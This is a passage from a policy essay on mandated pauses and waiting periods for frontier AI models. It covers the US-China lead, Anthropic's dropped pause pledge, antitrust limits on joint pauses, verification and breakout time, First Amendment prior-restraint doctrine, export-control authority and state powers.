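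A complete American halt would probably slow China somewhat, but the evidence is too thin to rely on having a full year.

### What 30 days, nine months and a year would cost

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and halts all work on more capable models. If China keeps its present speed, each month of the halt shortens the lead by a month. If losing access to better American models halves China's speed, each month shortens it by half a month.

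| Length of a complete halt | Lead left if China keeps its speed | Lead left if China's speed halves |
|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| **Nine months** | None; China is 3 months ahead | 1.5 months |
| **One year** | None; China is 6 months ahead | None; the two are level |

A single 30-day halt is tolerable under either assumption, but repeated halts add up. If a law required one before every generation, and each generation otherwise took 49 days, American companies would pause for 30 days out of every 79. If China kept its present pace, it would close the six-month lead in about 16 months.

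Few proposals would halt everything, though. A 30-day access window during which training continues would have almost no effect on capability, but it would shorten the lead in products by 30 days. On Raschka's measure, such a window would have cut the American lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from 93 days to 63. According to Interconnects, the time American companies already spend on testing before release is probably the largest reason Chinese models look so close, and it makes those models more attractive to customers. So far, demand for American models has been strong enough for their makers to withstand this disadvantage.

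The nine-month rule would also slow development rather than halt it. The time lost would grow as AI did more of the research, and could eventually exceed nine months, because each generation would start late.

### One company waiting alone

People who object to a company waiting alone assume that its competitors will carry on, that it will lose customers, staff and influence, and that the public will gain nothing because less careful companies will then lead development.

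Anthropic's record is the best-known case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

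On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect without that promise. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It was blunter with the press, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, as Qi recounts. The new policy went further, arguing that a pause by one developer while others moved ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

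*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

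Anthropic's argument is plausible for a long pause but much less convincing for a short one. If competitors would reach the same capability within weeks, stopping for a year would change little except which company sold the dangerous model. But nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its own pretraining by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone to join it, and OpenAI had unilaterally slowed work on Astra in August. Anthropic also had the highest-scoring public model in early December, by Raschka's figures, which made a six-week delay easier for it than for a company in third place.

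The February revision also shows a general weakness of voluntary holds, since a company can rewrite its own promise just when it becomes hard to keep. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A law that bound every American developer would remove the pressure from domestic competitors but not from foreign ones.

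### Why the companies can't simply agree

The companies could in principle solve the problem without a law by agreeing to wait together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to release better products before a certain date looks much like one. Customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

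A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law if companies agree to pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers' agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause on dangerous models might protect it, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on a judge accepting that distinction.

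Companies that sign separate contracts with the same auditor could still face antitrust liability, since courts can infer an agreement among competitors if each signs knowing that the others will. Companies can safely follow a rival's decision to wait, if each decides independently, or lobby together for a law that makes them all wait. The government can also shield companies from antitrust suits, as it did in 2020 when it used the Defense Production Act to protect those coordinating supplies of medical equipment.

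The conflict between antitrust and safety isn't limited to joint pauses. In Qi's model of release timing, adding competitors makes each firm hurry more, so breaking up a concentrated industry would worsen the race. But concentration has drawbacks that the model leaves out, including the power it would give to two or three companies. A statutory hold avoids having to choose between concentration and a faster race, because it slows every company without requiring them to cooperate.

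### Waiting only while it is safe to wait

A conditional hold lasts only as long as rivals stay far enough behind. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States tighten its limits if China regulates similarly and relax them if China speeds up. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies could return to full speed.

Such a hold requires a current estimate of what Chinese companies can do, including with unreleased models, but no treaty or foreign inspectors. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead when they halt completely, China continues at the same pace, intelligence about its models is two months old, and American companies need a month to restart. To avoid being overtaken, officials would have to order the restart while the lead still appeared to be three months. They would need a larger margin if China might be hiding a model. American companies that wanted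 the hold to end would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress.

A mutual delay lasts as long as each side can confirm that the other is waiting. A delay before release is the easiest to check, because anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. It is also the least useful for slowing a race, since both sides can keep training. A delay before training requires each country to know where the other's chips are and what they are being used for. A limit on using new models for research is the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to see what the models were being used to do.

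Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a long halt would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites; in 2025 that many cost about $500,000. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips, and verification would also draw on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. The ban would rule out even a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training used roughly four times the permitted computation.

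A 90-day reciprocal hold would need some of that ready beforehand, though not all of it. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to convince the other that it had stopped. Devices that confirm a data centre is running only existing models would let companies keep serving customers. Neither approach covers "dark compute", chips that the inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

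### Breakout time

Every agreement has to account for the risk of cheating. In nuclear diplomacy, one measure of this risk is breakout time, which is how long a country that abandoned its commitments would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to lengthen the country's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond.

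Applied to AI, the argument is that a limit set just below a dangerous capability would be useless, because a cheater could reach that capability before anyone reacted. The limit should be low enough that the breakout time, the time needed to get from the limit to the dangerous capability, is longer than detection and response combined. If inspectors need four months to discover a secret training run and governments need two more to stop it, the breakout time must exceed six months. If estimates of breakout time could be three times too long, negotiators should aim for an estimated 18 months. Some advocates want two to three years.

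Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and engineers can calculate exactly how much remains. Nobody can do that for a dangerous AI capability, partly because each better model speeds up research on the next. Inspectors would therefore have to watch research as well as chips. They would also have to revise the limit regularly, because better algorithms and a growing stock of chips would shorten the breakout time even if everyone complied.

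Open-weight models limit what any agreement can achieve, because a government can order companies to delete only their closed models. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed ones, so deleting every closed model would set a cheater back only about three months at the present pace. To lengthen the breakout time further, negotiators would have to limit chips and research, or reach an agreement before the next powerful model's weights became public.

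## Waiting periods and the United States Constitution

A mandated waiting period would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or permit rules that stop speech before it occurs. A waiting period is a prior restraint if training or releasing an AI model counts as speech. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it does, so a careful drafter would write a waiting period that courts could uphold either way.

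### Stopping speech in advance

In 1927 the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper, accused officials of protecting gangsters. A judge used a Minnesota law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers to stop it from publishing. The Supreme Court overturned the order in Near v. Minnesota (1931), holding that officials could sue for libel after a story came out but couldn't block its publication. The Court left a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

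In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lower courts had kept the *New York Times* from publishing the series for 15 days during the case, and three justices in the majority thought even that delay was unlawful. A mandated waiting period covers every model above a threshold, without evidence that any of them would cause such damage, so it couldn't pass Stewart's test.

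The government had more success blocking the publication of dangerous technical information. In March 1979, in United States v. Progressive, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on the enormous possible harm and on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allowed such orders. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed much of the same information and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the order, so the case is weak precedent, but it suggests that a judge who fears mass death may accept less certainty of harm than Stewart demanded, at least when Congress has authorised the restraint. A court order to withhold an open-weight model would likewise become pointless once someone leaked a copy.

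### Training, weights and services

Courts have come closest to these questions in cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said judges must also consider what the code does. A year later a third court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program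 did.

Training a model is mostly running computers. A hold on training would leave researchers free to write, publish and argue about training code, which is what Bernstein's case protects. The best argument that training is speech comes from Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold compares a developer's choice of training data and goals to a newspaper editor's choices. A rule can also burden speech by restricting its tools. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But a limit on computing power leaves the developer free to choose any data and goals, so it has little to do with editorial judgment.

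Published weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that nobody writes or can read the billions of numbers, which mainly control what a machine does. The fact that people can learn about a model from its weights does little to strengthen the claim, since people can also learn about padlocks from a padlock. Rozenshtein allows exceptions when someone publishes weights to protest regulation and when users need the weights to use the model at all. The second exception would matter most for people who run a model privately because no company offers it as a service.

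Selling access to a model looks most like speech, because customers get text. Salib (2024) rejects the views of scholars who think the text must be somebody's protected speech, whether the programmers' or even the AI's own. Salib argues that no person is communicating through a chatbot, because it can produce almost any opinion, including ones that neither its maker nor its user holds. Barthold replies that it doesn't matter who the speaker is, because Americans have a right to receive information.

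Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) was one of the first rulings on whether a language model's output is speech. A mother had sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed that reasoning.

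Many customers now use AI models to take actions rather than to get information. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't protect software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because its seller expected them to follow the instructions mechanically. An AI agent that writes code and runs it without anyone reading it is even less like conversation. A court could therefore treat a model's explanation of a software flaw as speech, but treat the same model's break-in to a network as the operation of a machine.

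### If a hold is a licence to speak

Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema manager, showed a film in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court allowed advance review of films only with three safeguards. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court. The court must decide promptly. The censor, not the exhibitor, must prove that the law allows a ban.

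Later cases show how short the period has to be. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the city went to court. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to take seized pictures to court and the court 60 days to decide. In 1972 an appeals court let the CIA review writings that its former employees had agreed to submit, but said that a review shouldn't take more than 30 days.

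Under these rules, the nine months of internal reviews and appeals in the 2024 Senate bill would be far too long if they kept a model off the market. The 72-hour emergency halt proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation fits much better, because the government must go to court or let the order lapse. The Ninth Circuit panel applied the same safeguards in Bernstein's case. The export rules gave officials 90 days to decide on a licence or refer it to the president, but the panel found them unconstitutional because they set no limit for the president and allowed no appeal to a court.

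### If a hold regulates conduct

The second path is the test from United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted to keep the draft running and would have punished him whatever message he meant to send. Under the test, a rule on conduct that happens to limit speech is lawful if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

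In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), people who wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana challenged a rule requiring permits for park events with more than 50 people. The rule gave officials 14 days to decide on an application, which they could extend by another 14. The Court held that Freedman's safeguards didn't apply because officials weren't judging what anyone would say. The rule needed only standards clear enough to guide officials and allow effective review in court.

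The closest recent case is TikTok v. Garland (2025). Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, where it had about 170 million users. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral because it aimed to stop China from collecting Americans' data, and upheld it unanimously. Since the Court allowed a threatened nationwide ban on a platform for speech, a temporary hold on an AI model has a good chance of being upheld too.

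In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) stresses that the level of protection depends on whether a rule targets a viewpoint, a subject or neither. A waiting period triggered by 10²⁶ training operations targets neither, but one triggered when a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on the content of the model's answers. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Capability tests identify dangerous models better than compute thresholds do, so lawmakers would have to weigh accuracy against legal risk. In its review of a federal bill, the Cato Institute recommends content-neutral standards limited to a list of catastrophic harms, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

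### Three designs under both tests

| Design | If it restricts speech | If it regulates conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **30-day window, then release** | Doubtful, because harmless models wait too and no court is involved | Probably lawful |
| **Approval with no deadline** | Unlawful | Lawful only with clear standards and effective court review |
| **No training before a set date** | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably lawful, if the government can show why the delay helps |

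Congress clearly couldn't make newspapers wait 30 days before each issue. In Freedman, the Supreme Court accepted a short delay so that officials could take a suspect film to court, but a simple access window delays every model, including harmless ones, without anyone making a decision about it. The window is much easier to defend as a rule on conduct than as a rule on speech. Three weeks is long enough for useful red-teaming, and customers keep their existing models in the meantime. Courts can still reject a content-neutral wait for being too long. In 2005 an appeals court struck down a Michigan city's requirement of 30 days' notice for marches, partly because marchers often respond to the news. That concern is weaker for product launches, which can usually be delayed a month without losing their purpose.

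An approval review with no deadline fails every part of the *Freedman* test. If a court treats the review as a rule on conduct instead of speech, its validity depends on the standards for approval. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 licensing plan, would need a list of requirements that nobody yet knows how to write. A secret list would be no better, because a court can't effectively review a refusal without knowing what the model had to do to pass. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that American developers can already lose a product under criteria the public has never seen.

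Clear standards that no current model can meet might still be lawful. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* compares such standards to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. The essay excludes cases in which officials reject applications unread or deliberately set the standard impossibly high.

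The legal analysis changes most for the training ban, depending on whether training counts as speech or conduct. If training is speech, the ban blocks it in advance without review of individual cases, and no court procedure could fix that. If training is conduct, the same features help the government defend the ban, because officials have no discretion to abuse and don't consider what any model says. The government would still need evidence that the delay reduces a real danger and that a milder measure, such as a rule on security during training, wouldn't work as well.

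The safest design for release combines the two paths. After a 30-day access period, the developer can release the model unless the government has gone to court and is proving that it is dangerous. A drafter would lose little by adding this, since an agency with strong evidence could still get a court order.

### The argument over approval rules

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argues that the government can lawfully require approval before release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the paper, calls it a starting point.

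Mark expects courts to protect training code and probably a model's outputs, but not its weights. Requiring approval could still be lawful because safety tests check for dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power or helping to build weapons, not opinions. Mark contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. If a court agreed that the tests were neutral, the government would need only an important interest, and preventing catastrophes easily qualifies.

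A court might instead decide that tests of a model's text regulate content, and apply strict scrutiny. Mark thinks an approval requirement could survive that too, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark compares that training to an open-weight model that would give terrorists skills they lack.

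The comparison with Holder is weak. The plaintiffs in that case wanted to work directly with two named groups, and the Court stressed that they could still speak independently in the groups' favour. A developer that releases a model to everybody isn't working with any group. Mark's more basic assumption is that an approval system would have clear criteria, but developers and regulators haven't worked those out.

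Opponents' best argument comes from Barthold and begins with the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The delay was small and the material came from a hostile government, but Americans had a right to read it. In an earlier case about a Los Angeles bookshop, the Court reasoned that a burden on the seller also burdens the public. By the same logic, a waiting period for a developer also delays its users. Adam Thierer of R Street said in a news report that Encode reposted that government control of model releases could amount to prior restraint.

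This is a convincing reason for a court to apply the First Amendment to a hold on release, whoever the speaker is, but not to strike the hold down. Unlike the postal law, which singled out political propaganda, a compute threshold applies regardless of subject. Barthold mostly attacks rules about what chatbots may say, such as bans on expert advice, and accepts that some narrow regulation is possible. TikTok's users also had a right to receive information, but they lost. Barthold considers that ruling an embarrassment, but lower courts have to follow it.

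### Why drug approval is not prior restraint

The FDA makes a drug company prove that its medicine is safe and wait for approval before selling it. Freedman would forbid this if selling a pill were speech, but it isn't, because a pill affects the body whatever anyone says about it. The company can still publish its trial results while it waits.

Courts review the FDA's actions more strictly when it regulates speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency couldn't reject health claims on dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would be enough. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising custom-made drugs. The FDA may still use a seller's claims as evidence that a product is meant as a drug.

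Information can also count as a product. Two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book, but it distinguished aircraft navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. So the reasoning behind drug approval probably applies to an agent that attacks a network or designs a protein by itself. It applies poorly to a chatbot that answers questions, because the harm depends on a reader understanding and acting on the answer, as with the hydrogen bomb article. Frontier models do both, and a developer releases them as one product.

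In a related political argument, the Cato Institute (2026) says that officials have more reason to retaliate against a product that can express opinions than against a medicine. This doesn't settle the legal question, but it explains why judges might want more safeguards for AI than for drugs.

### What the president can do without Congress

Congress could impose a hold by passing a law that meets these tests. The president needs an existing law to rely on, and the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because he had none. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast from a few weeks before the Fable 5 suspension, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive lacks clear authority to require vetting.

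The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often done this for chip sales to China, but had never before done it for all foreign nationals.

The act fits some parts of AI much better than others. Sending weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also be an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt isn't a release, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a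 release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls already covered such access.

The government could argue instead that particular answers are exports. Just Security notes that frontier models can probably generate export-controlled technical information. That might justify filtering those answers, but to ban the whole model, the government would need to prove that the filters don't work.

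Export law is also a poor basis for a general hold because it doesn't restrict sales to Americans. The Fable 5 directive affected them only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities. The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review, which is a serious weakness on either constitutional path. A court could have tested these issues when Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. Legion argued in its complaint, quoted in War on the Rocks, that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably ...". Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

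Emergency powers are no more promising. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, but its Berman Amendment excludes "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, largely because of that exclusion. The Supreme Court later upheld a separate TikTok law, which Congress passed in 2024. Mark argues that the Defense Production Act, another candidate, exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

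A vague new statute wouldn't be enough either. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and AI licensing surely qualifies. The agency would then have to write rules. By Mark's figures, White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60, and a second review up to 90. These steps could take up to 240 days in total, unless Congress shortened the process. At the early-2026 pace, a leading laboratory would release almost five models in that time.

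On paper, Executive Order 14409 avoids these problems because it is voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* observes that within weeks the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with hints of prosecution. To make such a claim, a developer would have to show that officials threatened it, which is difficult if it agreed to their request and wants to stay on good terms with them.

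### The Anthropic rulings

Two courts ruled in 2026 on whether the government had punished Anthropic for its views. Both cases began after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Lin had told the government in July that its position seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment".

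A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result about a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Two of the three judges held that the law authorised the Pentagon to drop Claude as a security risk. They agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the evidence they cited: the Pentagon had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract while the company was already campaigning for AI safety, and turned against it only when negotiations failed. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion, and so did not decide the speech claim.

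On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The court had not decided by then.

Neither court had to decide whether releasing a model is speech. The rulings matter more for a developer that suspects officials of delaying its approval for political reasons. The appeals court majority found that the defense secretary's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" didn't outweigh a plausible security reason and a timeline that fitted it. It also found that prompt notice of the reasons and a fair chance to respond satisfied due process. But that case was about what the government buys, and a court should demand more before letting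 officials stop a company from selling to everyone else.

### What states can do

The First Amendment limits states as much as it limits Congress, and the law in Near was a state law. States face two further limits.

The Constitution's commerce clause limits the waiting periods that states can impose, because courts read it as stopping states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all of that pork came from other states. A state can therefore probably make developers wait before selling a model to its residents. A state law that imposed a wait nationwide would be more likely to be struck down. In 1982 the Court struck down an Illinois law that made buyers give 20 days' notice before a takeover bid could take effect and let a state official delay the bid further. The law could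 block deals between people in other states, and its benefit to Illinois was too small to justify that. A state could also forbid large training runs within its borders, but developers could move them to another state.

The second limit is that Congress can override state law, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have done in part. A president can't do this by executive order alone, though in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* said that a federal ban on such laws would need about seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and that most likely nothing would pass.
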